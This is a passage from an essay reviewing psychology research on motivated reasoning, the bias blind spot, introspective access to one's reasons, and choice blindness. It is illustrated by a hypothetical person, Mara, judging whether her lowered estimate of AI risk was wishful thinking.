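The two will keep agreeing after any further evidence, as long as Mara's wish stays equally strong, so someone who saw only their later estimates couldn't tell which of them was wishful. The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). Researchers often don't know what people believed beforehand, and have only a proxy for what they want, such as the party they vote for. Little showed that in such cases, for every motivated reasoner, there is a hypothetical Bayesian with no wishes and different starting beliefs who would report exactly the same beliefs.

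Mara's friend knows that she started at 30%, which rules out the calm reader who started at 18%. But a calm Mara would also have gone from 30% to 10% if she thought the essay was strong enough to divide her odds by four. The friend would have to show that the essay justified only halving her odds, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

Random assignment controls for starting beliefs, which should be the same on average in both groups. The shock experiment also allows a more direct check, because a Bayesian should expect good and bad surprises to balance out on average. Half the patches were dangerous, so the average belief that a patch was dangerous should have been 50%. It was 48.6%, and the researchers calculate that chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

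Researchers can't randomly assign political loyalties, so the economist Michael Thaler looked for a question on which starting beliefs would make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), he asked people factual questions on subjects such as immigration and crime, and had them give the figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the truth was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they had to estimate how likely the source was to be truthful. Since they thought the truth was equally likely to be higher or lower, they should have expected a truthful source and a lying one to be equally likely to send either message (a diagnostic value of 1). A Bayesian would trust both messages equally, but people put more trust in the message that suited their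 party. The method depends on people's stated figure being the true midpoint of their beliefs.

In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler used the same approach for subjects on which almost everyone wants good news, such as cancer survival and infant mortality. He reported that people did not trust the good news more, and that his data ruled out an effect even a third as large as the political one. This is the best evidence here against the friend's suspicion. Simply preferring a world with less AI risk may have little effect on a person's estimate of it. Bias is more likely if the estimate has become a sign of belonging to a group, or if the person, like Mara, lies awake over it.

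### From a group to one person

Suppose an experimenter frightens 100 people picked at random, leaves another 100 calm, and shows them all the same ambiguous pattern. Sixty of the frightened people and 45 of the calm ones judge it safe. About 45 of the frightened people would presumably have judged it safe anyway. If fear never changes a judgment from safe to unsafe, the other 15, a quarter of the 60, judged it safe because they were afraid. But nothing shows which 15 they are, since all 60 would say with equal sincerity that they saw a safe pattern.

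The result depends heavily on assuming that fear pushes people in one direction only. Most participants in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments leaned towards the comforting answer, but some leaned towards the frightening one. If fear also turned ten people from "safe" to "dangerous", it must have turned 25 the other way to leave 60 answering "safe", and the share becomes 42%. In the most extreme case that fits the same totals, fear turned 55 people to "safe" and 40 to "dangerous", and the share is 92%.

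The first online experiment gives a real figure to compare with the invented one. With £8 on offer for accuracy, people mistook a loss pattern for a safe one 39.7% of the time, compared with an error rate of 28.8% when they had nothing to lose. If fear only pushed people towards answering "safe", it accounted for about 27% of the mistaken "safe" answers.

If Mara had been one of the 60, she could have said there was a 25% chance that fear explained her answer. But nobody has tested the hopeful essay on frightened and calm people like her, and she can't read it for the first time again in a better mood. The closest she could get to a personal test would be to look at striped patches for an hour. People in the online experiments did enough rounds to be scored individually, and their scores on one half of the rounds had a correlation of about 0.5 with their scores on the other half, where 1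 would be perfect agreement. Mara could therefore learn whether she tends to see what she hopes to see. That would help her choose a starting probability, but it wouldn't tell her what happened in April, and the tendency may not carry over from stripes to essays. An earlier study of how people take news about themselves found no significant correlation across three tasks, though it had few observations of each person.

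### How small biases might multiply

Most of these experiments isolate a single judgement, but someone thinking about AI risk makes many over months or years. Seth Herd, who studied the brain mechanisms behind cognitive biases before moving into AI safety research, estimated in 2026 how large the total bias might be. He considered four steps at which bias can enter: framing the question, choosing what to read, judging it, and remembering it. He counted each step twice because the people whose opinions we rely on went through the same steps with their own biases.

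Herd gave each step a multiplier for how much bias raises the odds of the favoured belief. For a very careful person, the four multipliers are 1.05, 1.10, 1.06 and 1.02, and their product is 1.25. He squared this to include other people's influence, which gives 1.56. Since biases don't all push the same way, he kept only 70% of the excess over 1, which leaves 1.39. Someone who should be at even odds therefore ends up at 1.39 to 1, or 58%. The other rows of the table use larger multipliers. The last column, which was added to Herd's figures, uses them to calculate what Mara's estimate would have been without the bias, if all of it had pushed her down to 10%.

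| Kind of thinker | Odds multiplied by | A fair 50% becomes | A biased 10% should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 1.39 | 58% | 13% |
| Careful about what they read | 2.30 | 69% | 20% |
| Typical | 6.60 | 86% | 42% |
| Strongly motivated, in an echo chamber | 44.70 | 97% | 83% |

Much of this is guesswork, as Herd admits, and he invites people to put in their own numbers. He found no usable measurements for framing. He assumed that social influence was about as strong as a person's own bias, and the 70% is a guess too. Even the numbers based on experiments required assumptions. In a pooled analysis of many studies, the odds that people would pick an article that agreed with them were about 1.9 times the odds that they would pick one that didn't. Herd used 1.9 as the factor by which a typical person's reading multiplies the odds of the belief itself. But how far one-sided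 reading shifts a belief depends on how many articles the person reads and how persuasive they are. If we keep only the effects Herd based on experiments, which are the typical thinker's own reading, judging and remembering, a fair 50% becomes 66% instead of 86%.

The numbers also cover every tendency to favour a belief, including a bias towards what a person already thinks. In April, that bias would have kept Mara's estimate closer to her old figure of 30%, while her wish for relief would have lowered it, so the last column probably overstates the correction she needs. Herd's argument for multiplying is more convincing than his totals. A bias of a few per cent at one step is easy to dismiss, but it can grow if later steps are biased in the same direction. To get her own figure, Mara would first have to decide which row of the table describes her, and people in an echo chamber are unlikely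 to recognise that the bottom row describes them.

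## Experiments on the bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Most people would probably place themselves near the top of Herd's table and put the people they disagree with lower down. This tendency could affect Mara when she judges her own revision, and a counterpart to it could affect her friend, who is judging someone else's.

### Rating oneself and other people

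In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. They could have been right, since students at a selective university may well reason better than most people. The researchers therefore asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap fell from 1.44 points to 0.80 but was still statistically significant.

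The second survey also covered three failings that people usually notice in themselves eventually: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take. Students did not claim to be less prone to these than their classmates. A third survey asked 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport about 16 biases. They thought they were less prone than other travellers to the eight that people seldom notice in themselves, but about equally prone to the eight that people often notice, such as cheering yourself up in hard times by thinking of someone worse off.

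People can deny a bias moments after showing it. In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other students there on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 expected it to rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. If about half of the 91 really were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong to think they were.

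In the last study, 20 pairs of strangers took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers made up the scores. They told one person in each pair that they had beaten most students and the other that they had done poorly. In 15 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. After reading about this bias, the members of those pairs rated how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves. Most of the difference came from the high scorers, who thought a low score had biased their partners against the test more than their own high score had biased them in its favor.

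### Why a search for bias finds nothing

Pronin's *The Introspection Illusion* (2009) offers an explanation that can be applied to Mara. To check whether she was biased when she read the essay, she looks for a feeling such as an urge to believe the author. She finds none, because the process that made the argument seem strong left no feeling behind. She remembers trying to be fair and concludes that she was, though a biased reading would have left her with much the same memories. That conclusion satisfies her, so she pays little attention to her behavior, such as how many gloomy articles she finished that month.

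Mara's friend can't feel what Mara felt, and has to go by Mara's behaviour and by what people are generally like. When people judge their own bias, they trust their introspection and discount their behaviour, but they do the reverse when they judge anyone else. Pronin calls this double standard the introspection illusion.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, looked for this double standard with the same bogus test, but this time they told all the test-takers that they had done poorly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard a recording of the thoughts. The harsher a test-taker was about the test, the more bias observers saw (a correlation of 0.48). Test-takers' judgements of their own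 bias were only weakly correlated with how harsh they had been (0.17, which could have been chance).

Hearing the thoughts made no difference to the observers, although most of them believed the recordings were genuine. So Mara probably couldn't reassure her friend by describing exactly what went through her mind. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased, as did only 1 of 32 people in a similar experiment on rating their own traits. The participants in both experiments were thinking about the task, not searching for a motive, and nobody knows how many of them were biased. Still, these figures make it plausible that a wishful person would find no motive 90% of the time, as the earlier example assumed.

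People may mean different things by "bias" when they judge themselves and when they judge others. Pronin and Kugler asked students what it would mean to be biased after a roulette wheel had landed on red four times in a row. When the question was about "you", 68% chose a definition based on thoughts, such as believing that black must be due. When it was about someone called Linda, only 42% did, and the rest chose one based on behaviour, such as placing an unusually large bet on black.

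In another experiment, researchers created a bias by attributing proposals with no obvious political slant at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. Students in California then voted on the proposals, and the party label strongly influenced their votes. Students who had consciously thought about their party's position admitted to more influence than students who hadn't. The students seem to have judged their bias by whether they had thought about the party, although how often they voted with it would have been a better measure.

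### Biases that people can feel or know about

People can notice a bias if it comes with a feeling, but they may misread the feeling. Pronin describes an experiment in which students at an elite American university read about a supposed plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern United States. Students from that region found the plan irritating and took their irritation as a sign of bias. The description was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been annoying people. North-easterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who didn't. They had just as much at stake in the plan, but they could blame their irritation on the paper. Mara could explain away her relief just as easily, perhaps by attributing it to the spring weather.

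The irritated students may also have been wrong to suspect themselves. About 91% of all the students opposed the plan, and students from other regions opposed it just as often. A feeling like this irritation shows that someone has a stake in the answer, but the stake may not have changed their opinion.

Even people who know that their method is biased may trust the result. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) gave participants a test and told them they had failed. Some then had to assess the test by focusing on its weaknesses, while others used an objective method or chose their own. Two more experiments used ratings of paintings. Participants acknowledged that the biased method was biased but still regarded the judgements they had made with it as objective. Similarly, Mara could admit that she had read only hopeful articles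 in April and still feel that she had weighed each one on its merits.

### Reading disagreement as bias

Mara's friend may be making the matching error. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) starts from naive realism, people's ordinary conviction that they see the world as it is. They therefore expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they look for something distorting that person's view, such as self-interest or pressure from friends, and can nearly always find a candidate.

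A friend who still puts the risk at 30% would therefore be inclined to suspect that Mara's 10% was wishful, whether or not it was. The same suspicion would deserve more weight from someone who also put the risk at about 10%, because it couldn't come from disagreement with her estimate.

Outsiders are sometimes right to be cynical. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross cite a study by Epley and Dunning in which students predicted how they and others would respond to a charity flower sale. They were roughly right about other people but underestimated how much self-interest would affect their own decisions. But in research by Miller and Ratner, people overestimated how much payment would influence blood donors and how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking restrictions. The friend's initial 80% probability that Mara's revision was motivated may partly reflect ordinary cynicism.

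### Intelligence, decision-making and advice

Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied well-known reasoning errors, such as judging a decision by its outcome. People with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

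Most biases become weaker as cognitive ability rises, but the blind spot is an exception. An article in the New Yorker mistakenly presented this exception as evidence that clever people are more prone to bias, as the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out. If Mara is clever, she may well make fewer reasoning errors than most people, but she shouldn't expect to be better at recognising the ones she makes.

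*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire on 14 biases to measure how much the blind spot varies from person to person. Of 661 American adults who completed it online, 85% rated the average American as more biased than themselves by a clear margin, and only one person clearly did the reverse. The gap varied widely between people but was fairly stable for each individual. When some participants from an earlier sample answered again eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80.

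A group of 100 people also took six tests of decision-making, which measured, for example, whether they would abandon a failing project after spending money on it. Their scores did not detectably correlate with the size of their blind spots. If Mara feels that she is unusually fair-minded, her friend can conclude almost nothing from that about whether she is.

The blind spot does affect how people use advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects from pictures. After each guess, people saw what they took to be another participant's answer and could revise their own. Those with larger blind spots moved less towards the other answer. In one version of the analysis, each extra point of blind spot on the seven-point scale went with moving about 5 percentage points less of the way. The effect is small, and few people care about the weights of household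 objects, but the result suggests that the people who are surest of their own fairness make the least use of outside opinions that could correct them.

### Could people be right about themselves?

Scopelliti and colleagues write that most people cannot be less biased than their peers, but most people can be less biased than average if "average" means the mean. If eight people in a group of ten have a bias of 2 on some scale and the other two have a bias of 7, the mean is 3, so eight of the ten could correctly say that they are less biased than average. The figure of 85% therefore doesn't prove that most of those people were wrong.

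The size of the ratings is better evidence. If everyone in that group of ten rated themselves accurately, their self-ratings would average 3, the same as an accurate rating of the average member. In the real surveys, people's self-ratings averaged well below their ratings of the typical person. If the people surveyed were typical of the group they compared themselves with, some of those ratings must have been wrong. But we can't tell from the gap who was wrong, or whether people were too easy on themselves or too hard on others.

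Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, suspect that the questionnaires encourage people to rate others as biased. The questions typically begin by stating that psychologists have found some bias in people. Participants who then rate the average person as biased may just be repeating what they have read, without implying anything about themselves. In the first of two experiments, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale and 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as this explanation predicts.

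However, the difference in variation is weak evidence. Participants all rated the same imaginary average person, but each rated a different self, so self-ratings should vary more under almost any explanation. Repeating the question also doesn't easily explain why Pronin and Kugler's test-takers ignored their own harshness when they judged their bias, though it could account for part of the gap in the surveys.

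Self-flattery is another possible explanation, and the 2002 airport survey gives it some support. The biases that people seldom notice in themselves also tended to be the embarrassing ones. Across the 16 biases, the travellers' claims to be less biased than others correlated at 0.70 with how badly the bias reflected on a person, and at only −0.42 with how noticeable it was. Pronin and colleagues concluded that both factors matter and reinforce each other, because people who notice a failing in themselves and can't get rid of it come to regard it as common and forgivable.

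Scopelliti and colleagues found evidence that vanity explains at most part of the bias blind spot. People with large blind spots were more likely than others to rate themselves above average at using a computer mouse, but also more likely to rate themselves below average at juggling. Someone who only wanted to look good would claim to be better at both. People with large blind spots seem to have considered how well they could do each task and forgotten that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle. Blind-spot scores were unrelated to narcissism and only weakly related to self-esteem.

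### Replications

The basic finding has held up well. Mandel and colleagues report that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the 2002 results in preregistered experiments in 2021. Mandel's group also ran two experiments with 1,057 participants and found a blind spot for all 18 biases. The gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1.5 points for Scopelliti's group. This may be partly because Mandel's participants compared themselves with other people taking the survey, while Scopelliti's compared themselves with the average American.

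The evidence for the introspection explanation was weaker. Pronin and Kugler had reported that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. The 404 people in Mandel and colleagues' second experiment reported relying more on general behaviour than on introspection for both kinds of judgement, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. The extent to which people followed the predicted pattern explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of their blind spots.

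This is evidence against introspection as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because the participants were reporting how they had reached their judgements, and people may not know that. The 2007 experiments with observers and test-takers were a more direct test, because the researchers could compare each judgement of bias with what the test-taker had done.

### Does it help to admit bias in general?

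Learning about the limits of introspection can eliminate the bias blind spot. Pronin and Kugler had some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them. Other students read an unrelated article. In what seemed to be a separate study, both groups then compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of their classmates. Students who had read about the experiments did not claim to be less biased than their classmates, while the other students did.

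In 2024, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge described another way to make people less lenient. They showed participants decisions and said that an algorithm trained on the participants' own choices had made them. People saw more bias, for example about race or age, in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical. They were also more willing to correct decisions they thought an algorithm had made. Seeing their choices as someone else's apparently helps people notice bias in them. But Mara has only one revision to look at, not a series of choices that could show a pattern.

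The students who read the article had become more modest, but nobody tested whether they could tell which of their judgements were biased. There are reasons to doubt that they could. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross had some students predict their own futures, including their chances of getting a good job or developing lung cancer, while others only imagined answering the questions. Those who made the predictions were less willing to accept that their answers might be biased. Unlike the others, they could remember trying to be realistic, and that memory could reassure them.

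Mara can still improve her estimate by assuming she is as prone to bias as most people. She raised it earlier from 10% to 16% by allowing a 40% chance that a wish had influenced her. If she had thought herself more careful than most people and allowed only a 10% chance, her estimate would have been 11.5%. The research on the blind spot is a reason not to make that exception for herself. She would have to make the same correction even if she had read the essay fairly, because the research is about people in general and not about what happened in April.

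## Experiments on whether people can report their own reasons

Correcting for the bias of people in general ignores whatever Mara knows about her own case. When her friend asks why she came down to 10%, she says she was persuaded by the essay's passage about a company that planted faults in its own systems to test its monitoring, which caught most of them. If people can usually tell what changed their minds, her answer is some evidence that the essay, rather than her wish to sleep, lowered her estimate. Psychologists have tested this ability for about fifty years, and their results seem to contradict each other.

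### Stockings, a teacher and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause, mostly from ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than remembering how they came to do it. Their answers are right when the real cause is one that people would ordinarily think of.

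In one of their experiments, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look along the whole row before choosing. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question.

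In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm teacher found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who saw the cold teacher said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged his accent. They had reversed cause and effect, and Mara could make the same mistake. She might have found the essay's arguments strong because she liked their conclusion, and then sincerely reported that the strength of the arguments had persuaded her.

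Nisbett and Nancy Bellows also compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long file about someone applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details from reader to reader, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file estimated how much such details would affect their own ratings.

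When readers explained how they had judged the applicant's intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. The readers' reports on their other ratings were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed. The outsiders did about as badly on these. Most people know that a good academic record makes a person seem clever, but few would guess that we tend to rate someone more favourably when we expect to meet them.

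Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's correct explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the one a stranger would give after hearing a general description of the situation. By that standard, Mara's account of April shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than her friend's guess.

These experiments had weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the results could reflect participants' ideas about what the researchers expected of them.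 They also objected that two people can give the same answer for different reasons, so the match between readers and outsiders doesn't prove that the readers were guessing.

The job-applicant experiment also couldn't measure how accurately any individual woman reported her own reasons. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the "real effect" of the spilled coffee was a difference between group averages. The spill may have put one reader off and made another like the applicant more, and both could have reported this correctly even though their reports didn't match the average. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their reasons.

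### Contents and processes

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel, what they plan to do and what has happened to them, usually better than any observer does. They called this knowledge of mental contents, and distinguished it from knowledge of the processes that produce them. They asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said that he knew exactly how, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. His answer didn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname, so he had mistaken one step for the whole process.

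Mara may likewise remember reading about the planted faults, thinking "so they do catch these things", and feeling a little better. Her memory of these contents may be good, but how they moved her from 30% to 10% is a process.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, defends introspection against the stocking experiment by arguing that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might observe her own decision accurately without detecting that the position of the stockings had influenced it. If she says that the last pair seemed softest, she may be right about how it seemed. The paper also argues that sceptics wrongly treat reasoning and looking back as introspection. This defence may succeed, but it doesn't help Mara much, because she wants to know about a cause.

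Wilson later decided that the 1977 argument had gone too far. In his book *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he accepted that people can know the causes of responses that come from conscious thought, but said they have to infer the causes of responses that come from the adaptive unconscious, his term for the many mental processes that run efficiently outside awareness. Wilson and Dunn contrast this with Freud's unconscious, in which thoughts are kept out of awareness because they are painful. In their account, the adaptive unconscious is outside awareness because consciousness has no access to most of the mind's workings.

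Joggers describe a hill as steeper after a long run than before it, although they can still tilt a board to match its slope accurately. Tiredness affects their description even though they have no reason to hide this from themselves. So even if Mara is entirely willing to discover that a wish influenced her, she may be unable to.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

By 2006, Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. But Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained that year, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, that nobody was continuing its experimental work. They had developed a method for continuing it, which they called choice blindness.

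Johansson, Hall and colleagues first described the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times with each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

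The researchers analysed 354 trials with a swap, and participants noticed only 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. People did no better when the two faces looked less alike. They noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they wanted, but even with unlike faces and unlimited time, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

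Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some explanations were plainly confabulated, because they mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either woman.

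Independent raters compared these explanations with ones that participants gave for their real choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The way an explanation sounds therefore has a diagnostic value close to 1, at least in this experiment. Mara's friend can't learn much from how fluently and with how much conviction she speaks about the planted faults.

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm even for real choices, and that truthful reports need special evidence, but their results don't establish this. Even if confabulated reports look just like truthful ones, that doesn't show how common they are. The card trick also depends on people losing track of what they chose, whereas Mara knows that she went from 30% to 10%. And choosing between photographs of strangers hardly matters to anyone. The researchers had no doubt that most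 people would have spotted the swaps if they had been told to look for them.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions, because people care more about those. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9, and then to read out and explain some of their answers. By then, a slip of paper with the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed versions of two of them. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale, even to fight crime and terrorism, would now appear to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

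People corrected about 47% of the reversals. Most did so at once and assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reversals they missed were large, averaging 4.4 points. Even when people had given the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

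Three raters estimated where each speaker stood by reading transcripts of the arguments, without knowing the speakers' ratings. Their estimates showed that the stronger the view a person seemed to hold after the reversal, the more strongly that person argued for it (a correlation of 0.71). Participants who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals. But politically active participants caught more reversals in statements about current controversies than in statements about general principles, so familiarity with a subject may offer some protection.

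The experimenter summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that…?", and some people may have agreed out of politeness. The researchers tried to prevent this by stressing that they had no political agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's opinions. They also report that people who had missed the reversals seemed genuinely surprised when told about the trick.

These participants had nothing obvious to gain from the reversed opinion, but they found arguments for it because they thought it was theirs. Once Mara thinks of 10% as her view, she will probably be able to defend it well, whether she adopted it because of the essay or because of her wish.

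Accepting a swapped choice can also affect what people prefer later. Lund University Cognitive Science's *Choice Blindness* (2011), a summary by the laboratory that developed the method, reports that when people chose again, they came to prefer the face they had originally rejected. The laboratory also found a substantial change in preferences between gambles for money and, a week before Sweden's 2010 election, influenced how people intended to vote. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier studies had found that people's preference for the swapped-in option rose within seconds.

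Hall, Johansson and Strandberg suggest that people in these experiments persuade themselves with the arguments they would normally use on others. If so, Mara may have grown more confident in the 10% figure each time she explained it between April and June. Her current confidence would therefore be a poor guide to how convincing she found the essay when she read it.

### Guided interviews

In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer helped participants return to the moment of choosing and describe what they had looked at, what they had felt and in what order. This kind of interview avoids asking people why they did something, because that invites them to come up with a theory. With the interviewer's help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. The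 researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions, but can become aware of it with the right method.

The improvement is impressive, but it has more than one possible explanation. The interviews may have helped people recover their reasons. They may also have helped people remember the face by making them think about it for longer, and someone who remembers the face can detect a swap without knowing why they chose it. Likewise, a participant who misses the swap without an interview may still know why they preferred the face they chose.

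An interview like this might help Mara remember that she read the passage about planted faults twice and skimmed the one about the test's limitations, which would be useful to know. But she would be trying to recall an evening two months ago, and would still have to infer why she skimmed.

### Comparing reported reasons with 100 choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide the best evidence that people often do know their reasons. They asked people to make 100 choices, either between pairs of rental homes or between pairs of films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers used a computer model to work out from the choices how much each feature had actually mattered.

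In the simplest version of the model, each feature has a weight, and the value of a home is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Suppose that someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.5 and 1.0:

Home A: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.2) = 0.715

Home B: (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 1.0) = 0.575

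This person should choose Home A. One choice reveals little about the weights, but a computer can search for the weights that best predict 100 choices. Unlike the job-applicant experiment, this method estimates each person's weights separately, so the researchers can compare them with what that person reported.

They also allowed for three shortcuts. People may consider only the feature they care about most, treat all the features they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each feature but not by how much. Earlier researchers had often assumed that everyone weighed everything in full. Only 40% of these participants did, so the earlier studies had probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

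The five main studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each observer saw all of one chooser's choices, tried to work out that person's weights and method, and was paid more for being accurate. The choosers received no such bonus.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between choosers' reported weights and the model's | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
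| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who described their method entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the second row shows that the rest also did well. Someone guessing would have described the method entirely correctly about one time in six. Experts evidently underestimated how much people know about their own choices. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, their average answer was 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher.

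The choosers also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, because they were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. The researchers think the choosers were probably introspecting, but acknowledge that the choosers might have been using other private knowledge. For example, someone who has always hated cramped rooms could infer that size must have mattered to her. If such inferences were the main explanation, people with more experience of choosing homes should have given better reports, and they didn't. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, background and so on were no more accurate than other observers, which also counts against that explanation.

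People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers gave them questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, as well as tests of attention and reasoning, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. These results suggest that if Mara feels she knows her own mind well, the feeling is only weak evidence that she does.

The conditions also made accurate reports easier, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed every feature that could matter. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has spelled them out. They also suggest that people might be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know that they are biased, or may know it and not want to admit it.

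That suggestion is plausible, though choices between homes and films couldn't test it. Someone who believes in giving for the sake of others, but gives mainly to be admired, has more reason to overlook or misreport the real motive than someone who sees nothing wrong with wanting admiration.

### Whether introspection can be trained

Adam Morris, who led the research on homes and films, has proposed that people could learn to introspect better. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), he compares introspection to an experiment in which viewers count the passes between basketball players in a video. Many of them are so focused on counting that they don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game, though they see the gorilla easily once they know to look for it.

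Morris suggests that people miss much of their own thinking for the same reason. When Mara reads an essay, she attends to AI companies and not to how she is judging what she reads. If he is right, some of the processes that Wilson places beyond introspection are merely unattended, and practice at attending to them would make people's reports more accurate. Many kinds of therapy and meditation assume something like this, but Morris argues that researchers have hardly tested it directly. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged in 1977 that their experiments didn't show what people could report if someone alerted them in advance and coached them.

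Morris and colleagues describe how to test this. Researchers would guide some people to pay attention to their own thinking while they chose, then check whether their reported weights came closer to the model's. Paying attention to their thinking shouldn't give people better theories about how humans choose homes, so any improvement would be hard to explain as better guesswork. Another test would use a subtle visual cue known to change how people choose. If people could say how the cue had changed their choices, they could hardly have inferred it from common sense.

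Success on homes and films wouldn't settle whether people can learn to detect a wish, because a person choosing a home doesn't mind finding out that she cares about kitchens. Training might also make people more confident in their explanations without making the explanations more accurate, so any such research would have to include the comparison with a model or with observers. Because the method depends on paying attention at the time, training that Mara began in June could help with the next essay she reads but not with the one she read in April.

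### What Mara can and can't report

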